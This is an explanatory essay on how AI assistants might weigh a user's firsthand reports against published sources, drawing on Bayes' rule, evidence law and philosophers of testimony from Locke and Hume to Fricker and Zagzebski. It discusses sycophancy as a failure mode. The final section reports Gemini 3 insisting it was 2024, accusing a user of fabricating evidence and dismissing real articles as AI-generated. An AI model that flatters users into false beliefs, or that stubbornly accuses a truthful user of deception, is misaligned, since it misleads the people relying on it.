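# How AI assistants should weigh a user's firsthand knowledge against published consensus

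## What the question is and how a witness's report is weighed

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer factual questions largely from the published record, including what their underlying language models learned in training from papers, reference works, official notices and news reports. Sometimes a user knows something that contradicts that record, for example because they took a drug or drove a road. A firsthand claim is a statement based on the user's own perception, experience or practice rather than on what they read or heard from someone else. How much an assistant should change its answer because of such a claim is partly an old question about testimony (a person's statement, taken as a reason to believe what they say) and partly a newer one about how developers train these systems.

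Suppose a hiker asks an assistant for the shortest way down to the village, and it gives her a route over a footbridge that the park's website lists as open. She replies that she was standing on the bank an hour ago and the bridge is out. An assistant that trusts published sources too much repeats that the bridge is open, ignoring the only current observation it has. If she later mentions that a herbal syrup cured her flu last winter, an assistant that defers to users too readily agrees and so endorses her mistake. Fixing one of these failures can cause the other. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models which deferred less to users also tended to be less responsive to well-supported corrections.

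### Five kinds of firsthand claim

Part of the difficulty is that "I know from experience" covers very different statements. They can be sorted, roughly, by how far they reach beyond what the speaker perceived:

1. A sensation of one's own: "my knee hurts when I walk downhill."
2. An event seen: "the bridge was out this morning."
3. A local or workplace fact: "the lower path floods every spring."
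4. The cause of something experienced: "the syrup cured my flu."
5. A general law: "this syrup cures flu."

Nobody is better placed to report a sensation than the person who has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), perhaps the most widely accepted view is that knowledge of one's own mental states, even where it falls short of certainty, is more secure than perception of the outside world. One argument for this is that errors can enter between a bridge and the sight of it, because one causes the other, whereas many philosophers think that a pain and the feeling of pain are the same thing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees. He suspects that our judgments about the world are more secure, and that they drive much of what we report about our experience. Still, no published finding could show that a user's knee doesn't hurt. The International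 Association for the Study of Pain advises that a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected, and notes that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish pain. But the user's authority covers only the sensation, and a user who says "I've torn a ligament" is also making a diagnosis. Descartes thought it very difficult to keep a judgment about a sensation to what the sensation itself contains.

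A witness's report of an event depends on eyesight and memory. American courts let an ordinary witness testify only from personal knowledge. According to the committee notes to *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, one of the federal rules of evidence, the witness must have had an opportunity to observe the fact and must have actually observed it. The witness's own word can be enough to meet this low bar. Under the commentary in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, a judge may reject the testimony if no reasonable juror could believe that the witness perceived the event.

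People go beyond what they observed without noticing. An evidence-law text, *§ 23.03 Opinion Rule*, describes a witness who leaves a room just as A advances on B with a clenched fist, and returns to find B wiping blood from his nose and A with skinned knuckles. If the witness says "A struck B", that is a deduction, probably a good one, about a moment the witness missed. In the same way, the hiker saw that the bridge was out but inferred that last night's storm took it. According to *§ 23.04 Key Points*, the law prefers primary sensory impressions to conclusions drawn from them. A lawyer whose question draws an objection on this ground can rephrase it to ask for the impressions.

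Reports of events also become outdated. Google Maps normally clears a driver's report of a crash or an obstruction if no other driver confirms it. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a glitch that left such reports on the map for hours or even days. Many were presumably true when the drivers sent them.

A local or workplace fact generalizes a little, from the days the speaker was there to the days they weren't. But the speaker has usually seen the thing many times, so the order of the list is only rough. For example, watching the lower path for ten springs gives better evidence than glimpsing a river once at dusk. The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the classic account of why outsiders lack this sort of knowledge. Hayek allowed that well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge,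 the knowledge of general rules, but he argued that practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else in knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place." His examples include the shipper who makes a living from half-empty steamers and the estate agent who knows of temporary openings. Statistics can't convey such knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, so his question was who should decide, not whom to believe, and he added that the "man on the spot" also needs information from outside his surroundings. His point about statistics still applies here, since a national flood map can be correct on average and wrong about the lower path.

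Claims about causes mislead because they look like reports of experience. The hiker experienced the flu, the syrup and the recovery, but not how the flu would have gone without the syrup, and her claim depends on that. People can be wrong even about the causes of their own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), whose subjects explained their preference for a product by its quality when all the products were identical. The product's position relative to the others had apparently influenced them. Wilson later narrowed the conclusion to causes that people aren't conscious of, which surely include the way a syrup acts on a virus.

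A general claim covers cases the speaker has never seen, so people who have pooled thousands of cases are better placed to judge it. However, one person's observation can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. If a manual states that a valve never sticks, a technician who had to free a stuck one can credibly report that the manual is wrong.

Users often combine an experience with a credential, and it helps to separate the two. "I'm a nurse, and this drug is safe" is a different sort of statement from "I gave this drug on Tuesday and the patient came out in hives." The law handles them under separate rules, and North Dakota Courts point out that an expert's opinion need not rest on the expert's own perception. A court can examine an expert's qualifications, but an assistant usually can't check whether a user is really a nurse. Often it doesn't need to, because it can look up most of what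 a nurse knows as a nurse in the published record, though not the patient's hives. A credential does make a misperception less likely when the observation itself takes training, as when a structural engineer reports that a crack runs through a weld.

### Consensus and scope

Consensus here means the part of the published record on which most experts agree. Every finding in it has a scope, meaning the places, times, people and conditions it covers. Quite a few contradictions between users and publications disappear once the scope is clear. Crowe (2026), in *You Probably Shouldn’t Use Google Maps for Hiking*, relays the story of hikers in British Columbia who saw a walking time of 5 hours and 13 minutes on Google Maps. The hike can take 8 to 14 hours, many people spread it over two or three days, and rescuers had to bring the party out. The estimate was based on urban walking, which in Crowe's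 experience is two to three times faster than hiking in mountains. The error was applying that estimate to a mountain trail, so a local who told an assistant "that trail takes ten hours" would not have contradicted any finding about walking in cities.

Published information can also be wrong because it is out of date. In July 2026, some navigation routes near Pittsburgh still sent drivers onto a street that was closed for construction (WPXI, *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street*, 2026). *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which Google Maps showed the A9, a major Scottish road, as closed when anyone driving on it could have seen that it was open.

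### Bayes' rule in odds form

These considerations can be put into one formula. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. The prior odds are the odds before anyone takes the report into account, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives the rule that connects them:

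posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a report as evidence. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A witness can be treated as a medical diagnostic test, for which the corresponding ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule*, from a guide to forensic science, gives the same formula for comparing any two competing accounts of a piece of evidence.

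The first example is the bridge, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that one in a hundred footbridges listed as open is actually out, so the prior odds are 1:99. If the bridge is out, a hiker on this route tells the assistant so with probability 0.6 (some turn back before reaching it, and some don't bother to report it). If the bridge is standing, a hiker says it is out with probability 0.003, perhaps because she is at the wrong river or is joking. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.003 = 200, so the posterior odds are 200:99, and the probability that the bridge is out rises from 1% to about 67%.

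The result depends mostly on the 0.003, the chance of hearing this report if it were false. Had it been 0.03, the ratio would have been 20 and the result about 17%. To weigh the report, an assistant should therefore consider how someone might come to say this when it isn't so. One way is deliberate deception. deCourville recalls a German artist who in 2020 faked a traffic jam on Google Maps with 99 phones. But few people who need to cross the river have a reason to lie to an assistant about a footbridge.

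Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior odds that the syrup cures flu are 1:9,999. Someone who takes it reports getting better with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.9 if it doesn't, because flu usually passes anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, so one such report raises the probability that the syrup works from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

In the second example, the syrup claim remained improbable both because its prior was low and because her report was weak evidence. If the claim had started at even odds, her report would have raised it only from 50% to 51%. A report as strong as the one about the bridge, with a ratio of 200, would have raised the syrup claim from 1 in 10,000 to about 2%, which is still improbable but far more likely than before. The strength of a report is separate from how probable the claim is afterwards, so an assistant can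 acknowledge a strong report without accepting the claim.

The hiker is equally sincere in both reports, which rules out lying. How much weight each report deserves then depends on whether she would say the same thing if the claim were false. She almost certainly would in the case of the syrup, so that report deserves almost no weight, while her first report deserves a great deal. An assistant that judges users by how honest or certain they sound will wrongly give both reports the same credit.

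The formula also helps with claims that don't appear in the literature. Suppose a user reports a side effect that no leaflet or paper mentions. If trials enrolled thousands of patients and the staff asked every one of them about this symptom, a real effect would probably have shown up. Let the probability of finding nothing in print be 0.05 if the effect is real and 0.95 if it isn't (these numbers are also invented). The absence of reports then divides the odds that the effect is real by 19. If no trial staff asked about the symptom, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.99, and the absence of reports barely changes the odds. People say "there is no evidence for that" in both situations, so an assistant that uses the phrase without finding out which one applies may present a gap in research as a consensus.

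The formula doesn't supply the numbers, and an assistant rarely knows how often hikers are wrong about bridges. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute among philosophers over whether trust in a speaker has to rest on such facts or is a basic source of justification. Rough figures are often enough, though. It makes little difference whether the ratio for the bridge is 100 or 300, as long as the assistant doesn't confuse it with 1.06.

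### Sycophancy, and the step from belief to advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along too readily with what a user seems to believe or prefer, even at the expense of sound judgment. In factual sycophancy, the model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject, because the user seems to believe it.

The word "excessive" matters because changing an answer is not in itself sycophantic. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so only the part of the shift that the evidence doesn't justify is sycophantic. By that standard, an assistant reasons properly when it goes from 1% to 67% on the bridge, but not when it goes from 1 in 10,000 to "glad it worked for you." *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes pressure messages, which only disagree ("are you sure?"), from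 evidence messages, which add relevant information. Firsthand claims don't fit neatly into either category, because the user provides no document but may be telling the model something it couldn't otherwise learn.

Shapira and colleagues add that one should judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by the outcome. If the hiker was at the wrong river after all, the assistant was still right to move to 67%. Endorsing the syrup would have been wrong even if a trial later found that it works.

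The assistant's advice should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probability that the footbridge is out. Suppose a detour by the road bridge takes an extra hour, and walking down to a missing footbridge late in the day is as bad as losing twenty hours. The detour is then the better advice whenever the probability that the footbridge is out exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. So even if the assistant thinks she is probably mistaken, and puts that probability at only 17%, it should recommend the road. It can do this without pretending to be convinced, by telling her that the park still lists the footbridge as open, that she should plan as if it were out, and that the park office would want to know.

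Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*, reported on a lawsuit in North Carolina in which the family of Philip Paxson sued Google after he drowned in September 2022. According to the filing, Google Maps had directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. The filing includes emails from a local resident who used the map's correction feature in September 2020 to warn that Google Maps was sending drivers over the bridge. In November 2020, Google confirmed that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family alleges that it then did nothing. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, Google could have acted on her report long before it was sure the report was correct, since a warning on the map while somebody checked would at most have made drivers take a detour.

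False alarms also do harm, and the harm grows with the number of people who get the same advice. When Google Maps showed the A9 as closed, it sent drivers onto a single-lane road through Perthshire villages. deCourville describes traffic so dense that some drivers had to reverse out, and others speeding past people's homes. A hiker who takes an unnecessary detour loses an hour. Before showing a main road as closed to everybody on one person's word, a service would need a higher probability that the report is true, or a quick way to check it.

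With the syrup, the probability stays at 1 in 9,500 whatever she plans to do with it, but the advice should depend on her plans. If she means to take it next winter along with rest and fluids, the assistant can just mention that flu tends to clear up by itself. If she means to give it to her elderly father instead of calling his doctor, the assistant should tell her plainly that her recovery is no reason to think the syrup will help him, and that he needs the doctor.

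## The king of Siam and the ice: what philosophers say about believing witnesses

The hiker's report about the footbridge is easy to believe because everyone knows that bridges sometimes fall. Philosophers have mostly argued about a harder case, in which an apparently honest witness reports something the hearer has never known to happen. The standard example comes from the fourth book of John Locke's *Essay* of 1690 (in Project Gutenberg's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*). A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam, now Thailand, that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant if there were one there. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then because he took him for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie."

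According to Locke, people who can't be certain of something can judge how probable it is from their own experience and from what others say about theirs. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked across a frozen pond has both to go on, while someone from the tropics who has never heard of ice has only the testimony. How far to believe it then depends on how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, whether their story is consistent, whether anyone contradicts them and whether they would gain by lying. The king had formed a view of the one Dutchman's honesty, but nothing in the story suggests that he looked for another witness.

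Locke doesn't condemn the king for his disbelief. He observes that when a report contradicts all of a man's experience, even a witness with a spotless reputation will hardly persuade him, and he thought witnesses and circumstances vary too much for anyone to give exact rules. But he denied that other people's opinions are a true ground of probability. If they were, he wrote, men would have reason to be Catholics in Spain and Protestants in England. So if the whole court had agreed that water never hardens, the king would have learned nothing about Holland, since presumably none of them had been there. Locke also held that a report loses force with every person it passes through, just as English courts accepted an attested copy of a record but not a copy of a copy. He was well practised with travellers' reports. In *Locke and Travel Literature*, Di Biase (2022) counts 195 travel books in his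 library, including an account of a voyage to Siam.

### Hume's defence of the prince

In "Of Miracles", a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence." If a hundred observations favour one outcome and fifty favour the other, he should expect the first only with doubt, but if just one observation goes against the hundred, he can be fairly sure. In general he should subtract the smaller number from the larger and believe in proportion to the difference.

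Hume applied the same rule to witnesses. He argued that we trust them only because we have found that reports usually match the facts. We trust them less when they are few, contradict each other, have an interest in what they say, hesitate, or insist too violently. We should also trust them less when they report something unusual, because our experience of honest witnesses then conflicts with our experience of how things normally go, and each offsets the other in proportion to its strength. The Romans had a saying that they would not believe such a story even from Cato. The extreme case is an event that contradicts entirely uniform experience, such as a dead man's return to life. Hume concluded that testimony could establish such an event only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

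By this reasoning, reports of ice seem incredible in Siam. The first edition of Hume's essay didn't address this difficulty, although it was already well known. Earman, a philosopher of science, recounts Hume's later response in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), an attack on the essay. A critic whose book Hume had read in manuscript implicitly reproached him for his silence, and in 1750 Hume added a paragraph about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. He then sent the printer a further note, which arrived so late that it went on the last page.

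Hume said the prince "reasoned justly" in requiring very strong testimony, because frost came from a state of nature he didn't know. Frost did not conform to his experience, but it was not *contrary* to it either. In the late note, Hume explains the difference. The people of Sumatra have always seen water flow in their own climate, so they ought to regard their rivers freezing as a prodigy. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what it does there. Hume granted that they couldn't have guessed by analogy that water freezes, since it turns hard all at once rather than stiffening gradually as the air cools.

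This is the idea of scope again, applied to one man's experience instead of a published finding. The king's extensive knowledge of water covered only warm places. Hume would have told him to doubt the ambassador and ask for much better evidence, but would not have let him say he was sure the man lied.

Earman thinks the defence fails. He argues that freezing is as contrary to the experience of someone who has never seen solid water as a resurrection is to ours. Hume can answer that the circumstances differ, but the prince doesn't know that temperature is the circumstance that matters. People have to discover this, and any inference from experience goes from conditions someone has observed to conditions they haven't. Hume can't appeal to the experience of all mankind either, because the prince could learn of it only through testimony, which is what Hume is weighing against experience. Besides,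 there was probably a time when all human beings lived in hot parts of Africa and nobody had seen ice.

Hume called uniform experience a "proof", which he defined elsewhere as leaving no room for doubt, and Earman takes that to mean a probability of 1. If the king assigns a probability of 1 to water always being liquid, his prior odds for ice are zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero, so no number of Dutch witnesses could persuade him. Scientists don't reason this way. Physicists have never seen a proton decay, but they still spend money on experiments to find out whether one will. But if the probability is even slightly below 1, the marvellous and the miraculous differ only in degree, and Hume loses the sharp distinction he wanted between them.

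Hume's text is less rigid than this in places. He wrote about weighing proof against proof, and he allowed that if all authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days in January 1600, philosophers should accept it and look for the cause. But he would still have suspected a trick if all historians agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her grave and come back to rule for three years. Earman's criticism shows that the contrast between "contrary to" and "outside" experience can't support a proof, though the contrast still seems sound as advice to a hearer. The king could have noticed, without a theory of freezing, that he had never been anywhere cold. Earman points out that the prince must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, which should have made him give ice some small probability from the start.

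### Price, the newspaper and the lottery

Richard Price was a minister and a pioneer of actuarial mathematics who arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. His reply to Hume, which Earman reprints, appeared in 1767. Price read Hume as telling us to reject a report whenever the reported event is less likely than the witness being wrong. He thought nobody could live by this rule, and gave two examples that Earman's paraphrase combines.

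One example is about a newspaper, which mostly prints uncommon things: a man alive in his hundredth year, somebody killed by lightning, a woman delivered of triplets. Suppose the paper carries nine such reports and two in three are true. Each event is much rarer than a mistake in the paper, so under the rule a reader should reject all nine, even though six are true. The other example is a lottery. Any particular result is very improbable before the draw, yet if an ordinary person says that number 1500 came up first, we rightly believe it at once.

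The likelihood ratio shows why. Suppose there are 50,000 tickets and a witness who names the right number nine times in ten. When she errs, she is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers. The prior odds that 1500 won are 1:49,999. If it did win, she says so with probability 0.9. If it didn't, she must both err and name 1500, and the probability of that is 0.1 / 49,999, or about one in 500,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 450,000, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 9:1. The number's improbability cancels out, so the listener can trust this report exactly as much as any other from the same witness.

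Price went further and claimed that this always happens. If an honest witness is wrong one time in ten, he said, her report gives odds of nine to one in favour of any event that the senses can judge, however improbable it was beforehand. Earman, using an analysis by the mathematician Laplace, shows that this is a mistake. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten draws a ball and says it is white. The prior odds were 1:999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 1:111, and she is almost certainly wrong. If the urn held one ball of each colour, the same report would be 90% likely to be true.

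The two witnesses are equally careful. In the lottery, a mistaken witness could name any of 49,999 wrong numbers, and only one of those mistakes produces the false report "1500". In the urn, every time the witness mistakes a black ball she says "white", so false reports of white accumulate while true ones stay rare. Hume's claim that testimony weakens as the event becomes more unusual therefore holds for the urn but not for the lottery.

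Price refutes the practice of rejecting a report simply because the event is rarer than an error. But Hume's suspicion of strange stories still holds when a mistaken or dishonest witness would be likely to tell that very story.

Is ice more like the lottery or the urn? If the ambassador had wanted to invent a wonder, he had thousands to choose from, and he was unlikely to hit on water that bears an elephant by chance, which makes his report more credible. But people who make things up don't choose at random. Price noted that we believe a report that number 1500 was drawn first, but hesitate if we hear it was number 1, since somebody might say that for effect. If a company has bet on a number, a stranger who announces that number is more credible if he doesn't know about the bet. Hume made a similar point about village gossip. When two young people of equal rank meet twice, the neighbours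 say they will marry, because they enjoy spreading such news whether or not it is true.

Hume wrote to Price that Price's argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". He asked for more time to consider it, and no record of his conclusion survives.

Hume and Price agreed more about the king than their dispute suggests. Price attributed the king's disbelief to ignorance, saying he had forgotten that what always happens in some circumstances may not happen in others. Price would have told him to consider how little of nature he had seen, and then to judge how reliable the ambassador's report was instead of hastily rejecting it.

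George Campbell, another of Hume's critics, gave an example much like the hiker's. A ferry has crossed a river safely two thousand times. A stranger, who says he was standing on the bank, reports that it has just gone down with its passengers. Campbell thought that anyone with common sense would count this as real evidence, and that nobody could sensibly subtract one loss from two thousand crossings. The crossings don't contradict the loss, because both can have happened. The report would be undermined by a second traveller who saw the boat come in, or by news that the stranger enjoys frightening people. Campbell went too far when he added that past experience then counts for almost nothing. It still sets the prior odds, and if the stranger's report is weak, those odds may decide the matter. But he was right that a hearer who doubts a witness will usually learn more from evidence about that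 event or that witness than from another hundred examples of what normally happens.

Price also noticed that the two sides of Hume's balance overlap. Following an earlier critic, he wrote that most of what we call experience is other people's testimony. The king had seen only some of Siam's rivers and had heard about the rest. The published record is also mostly testimony, so a reader who weighs it against a witness's account is largely comparing some people's observations with another's, and can reasonably ask who saw what, and where, in both cases.

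Enough independent witnesses can overcome a very low prior. Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that they could establish even a miracle. Earman's version of the argument requires only that each witness is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. To use invented numbers, suppose the king thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that ice exists, and each Dutchman's report is ten times as probable if it does. Six independent reports bring him to even odds, and nine make it about a thousand to one in favor of ice. But if all nine are sailors repeating what the ambassador told them, he effectively has only one report. The king would have done best to send for other Dutchmen and question them separately, before they could confer.

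### Does a witness have to earn belief?

Hume assumed that a hearer needs evidence that witnesses are reliable, but many philosophers now deny this. Gelfert (2018) explains in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge from what others tell them, but disagree about how and when this happens.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. He thought children believe everything they are told, and become more selective after people have deceived them. On this view, people can trust testimony as they trust their eyesight, without first proving it reliable. A hearer has a right to believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. A defeater is undefeated if nothing has yet answered it.

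The best argument for default trust is that the alternative seems impossible to carry out. C. A. J. Coady pointed out that nobody has personally checked more than a small part of what they believe about history, medicine or biology. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difficulty with someone who wants to confirm Alice's word and may have to ask Bill, then ask Carly about Bill, and so on until they run out of people or come back to Alice. Tyler Burge tried to justify default trust without surveying speakers. He argued that a message we can understand presumably comes from a rational source, which presumably aims at truth, so we are entitled to accept the message unless we have stronger reasons not to.

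Critics reply that believing witnesses whenever we have no reason to doubt them licenses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. It records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but also doesn't know whether these aliens keep diaries, write fiction or lie. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe it.

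Reid would have approved of the king's behaviour until the king heard about the elephant. Reid's theory gives less guidance after that, because it describes how a hearer should treat a witness before there is a reason for doubt. The king had such a reason, since he had only ever seen liquid water. Default trust then lapses until somebody answers the doubt, for example by pointing out that it is never cold in Siam. The same happens whenever a firsthand claim contradicts something the hearer already has good reason to believe.

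Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility" (1994) defends the opposite view, that speakers must earn belief. She argues that the hearer should judge whether *this* speaker is sincere and competent on *this* subject on *this* occasion. That doesn't require proof that people in general tell the truth, so it avoids Coady's difficulty. It makes sense to judge case by case, because a friend may be an excellent source on which music he likes and a poor one on politics.

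The main worry about Fricker's view is that it asks too much of listeners. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without being able to assess them. A traveller in a foreign city who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Some psychological research suggests that adults aren't good at detecting false testimony either. Fricker exempts young children, and other defenders say that the traveller can rely on clues in the situation, such as the fact that few people have anything to gain from misdirecting tourists. These answers help, but they also make the required reasons so easy to find that the view becomes close to default trust.

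Fricker would have asked more of the king than anyone else in this debate would. His remark about a "sober fair man" concerned only sincerity, and he should also have considered competence. The ambassador was far more competent on this subject than anyone at court, since he had lived through Dutch winters and needed no special learning to see people walking on a canal. The king might also have asked what the man stood to gain. An ambassador who depends on being believed has little reason to risk his credibility by inventing a story about an elephant. But the king's trust had a weak basis, because he had apparently never checked any of the earlier strange stories and was judging the ambassador more by his manner than by a record of being right.

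Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that the speaker must be reliable and the hearer must have some reason to rely on the speaker, though only enough to make doing so not irrational. This view is appealing because it explains two different failures. The finder of the notebook has no reason to trust it, so she doesn't learn about the tigers even if the aliens keep accurate diaries. Someone with excellent reasons to trust a skilled fraud doesn't learn anything from him either, because the fraud is unreliable.

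Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that mixed views still suffer from the problems that motivated them. For example, small children may be unable to meet even a weak requirement to have reasons for believing what they are told. Mixed views also have a practical limit, because the king can work on his own reasons but can't directly see whether the ambassador is reliable. Lackey's theory explains why he could have *known* about ice on the ambassador's word, once someone had dealt with his doubt about the climate. Until then, its guidance for him is a milder version of Fricker's.

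### When an expert contradicts the witness

Locke's story could also include a court scholar, the most learned man in Siam, who assures the king that water can't harden. The king would then have to choose between an expert and a witness.

Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) deals with a neighbouring problem, in which two experts disagree and a layperson can't follow the technical arguments. Goldman listed five things that the layperson can still use:

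- how the two argue, and in particular who answers the other's objections and who avoids them;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including degrees and accreditation;
- whether either has an interest or a bias;
- how often each has been right before.

He had the most hope for track records. A layperson can't judge an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can check whether it happens on the predicted day. He was warier of the first test, because quick and confident debating may reflect debating skill rather than expertise.

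His most relevant point is about how much weight to give the number of people who agree. Suppose a guru has a hundred followers who believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. In Bayesian terms, each follower's likelihood ratio is 1. A second expert adds weight only to the extent that she would have noticed if the first was mistaken.

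The court scholar may have forty-nine colleagues who share his opinion. If none of the fifty has left the tropics, they would all say that water never hardens, whether or not the canals freeze in Amsterdam. The first scholar therefore tells the king hardly anything about Dutch winters, and the other forty-nine add nothing. Locke reached a similar conclusion when he refused to count opinions. Consensus can still be strong evidence when it rests on observation. If fifty scholars had each spent a January in Holland and seen no ice, their agreement would be nearly decisive.

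Goldman's tests have an obvious gap, because a layperson often learns about track records, credentials and biases from more testimony. He didn't claim that the tests always work. He also designed them for experts, so they suit witnesses badly in one respect. The ambassador has no standing in natural philosophy and would do poorly on credentials, but he doesn't need any to report what he saw. (Sociologists of science use the phrase "lay expertise" for the more developed knowledge that people without credentials gain through practice.) Goldman would have told the king to compare the two men's records on matters he could check and, if he cared enough, to send someone to Holland in January to see whether the water froze.

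Linda Zagzebski argues for stronger deference to experts. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that when I have good grounds to think someone is more likely than I am to be right about a question, that person's belief should *replace* my own reasons on that question rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and Zagzebski adapted it from Joseph Raz's account of political authority.

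An invented example illustrates the argument. An authority answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right on 27 of those. If the layperson always defers, he scores 90. If he overrules the authority on the half of their disagreements where he feels most strongly, and the strength of his feeling is unrelated to who is right, his score falls to 80, and it falls further the more often he overrules.

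Lackey objects that people who set aside their own reasons and defer to an authority have no defence against a bad one. If a trusted religious leader tells his followers to believe something monstrous, they have already set aside the reasons that would have let them see that it is. Zagzebski can reply that the followers may still lose their grounds for treating him as an authority. But one of the best grounds for rejecting his authority is that he has said something monstrous, and they need the reasons they set aside to recognise that. Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers, like an expert witness who gives evidence to a jury but doesn't deliver the verdict.

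A more specific limit applies to firsthand claims. The calculation assumes that the layperson can't tell which disagreements he is right about, but sometimes he can, because he saw something the authority didn't. In Raz's favourite example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who bases her decision on the reasons they give her. Afterwards they shouldn't weigh her decision against those reasons, since she has already counted them. But she hasn't counted a fact that came to light after the hearing. A witness's new observation is like that fact, and pre-emption gives no good reason to discard it.

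Zagzebski's advice to the king would depend on whom he had good grounds to treat as the authority. If it was the ambassador, on the subject of Holland, the king should have believed in the ice and stopped weighing his own experience of rivers. If it was the scholar, the king should have dismissed the ambassador, and pre-emption would have kept him in error. The theory works only as well as the hearer's judgment of where an authority's competence ends, and a scholar's knowledge of water in Siam does not extend to Amsterdam.

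### Prejudice against the speaker

The positions so far assume that a hearer who misjudges a speaker's credibility has made a mistake, but sometimes he has also wronged her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker (not to be confused with Elizabeth Fricker) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes a growing literature on the subject.

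One of her main cases is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, although the physical evidence supports his account. Another comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her partner Dickie, but Dickie's father dismisses her by contrasting female intuition with facts. Because he classes what she knows as intuition, he never weighs it as evidence.

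A hearer can unfairly doubt a speaker without committing an injustice in Fricker's sense. He may doubt an honest man because the man looks shifty, and simply be unlucky. A prejudiced hearer, as Fricker defines prejudice, resists contrary evidence because he has some emotional stake in his belief. Her definition helps in assessing an awkward passage in Hume, who counted it against miracles that reports of them abound among "ignorant and barbarous nations". This might have been a fair use of track records if he had compared how often reports from different places turned out to be true, but he offered no such comparison. A hearer who gives a speaker less credibility because of the group she belongs to should be able to say what evidence would change his mind.

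Fricker wants hearers to make a habit of correcting for prejudice. Those who suspect it has lowered their estimate of a speaker's credibility should raise that estimate, or hold off judgment and look for more evidence. She gives no formula for how much to raise it, so a hearer may overcorrect. Elizabeth Anderson argues that individual virtue isn't enough, because people rarely notice their own bias, and that institutions need procedures that give everyone a fair hearing. Fricker concentrated on speakers who get too little credibility, but José Medina argues that credibility is often comparative. When two people contradict each other, such as an expert and a witness, giving one too much credibility can mean giving the other too little. The king might have no prejudice against Dutchmen and still wrong the ambassador by being too impressed by the scholar.

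Nothing in Locke's version suggests that the king disbelieved the ambassador because he was a foreigner. He had believed the stories that were merely strange, and doubted the ambassador only when he heard about the ice. He then went beyond disbelief and called a man he had thought honest a liar, without considering that either of them might be mistaken. Fricker could still ask whether he would have said the same to a Siamese nobleman who came back from the north with the same story.

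## Gemini 3 and the user who said it was 2025

A language model's training data stops at some date, but people go on using the model long afterwards. Its knowledge is limited in time, much as the king of Siam's knowledge of water was limited to a warm country. In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and told it what year it was. It answered that the year was 2024 and that he must be tricking it.

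*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account. He gave the model images and articles from what it regarded as the future, and it accused him of making them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were fake and listed the "dead giveaways". When he supplied Google Image Search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated too. He then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 looked up the news and conceded that he had been right. It also apologized for "gaslighting" him, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year* (2025).

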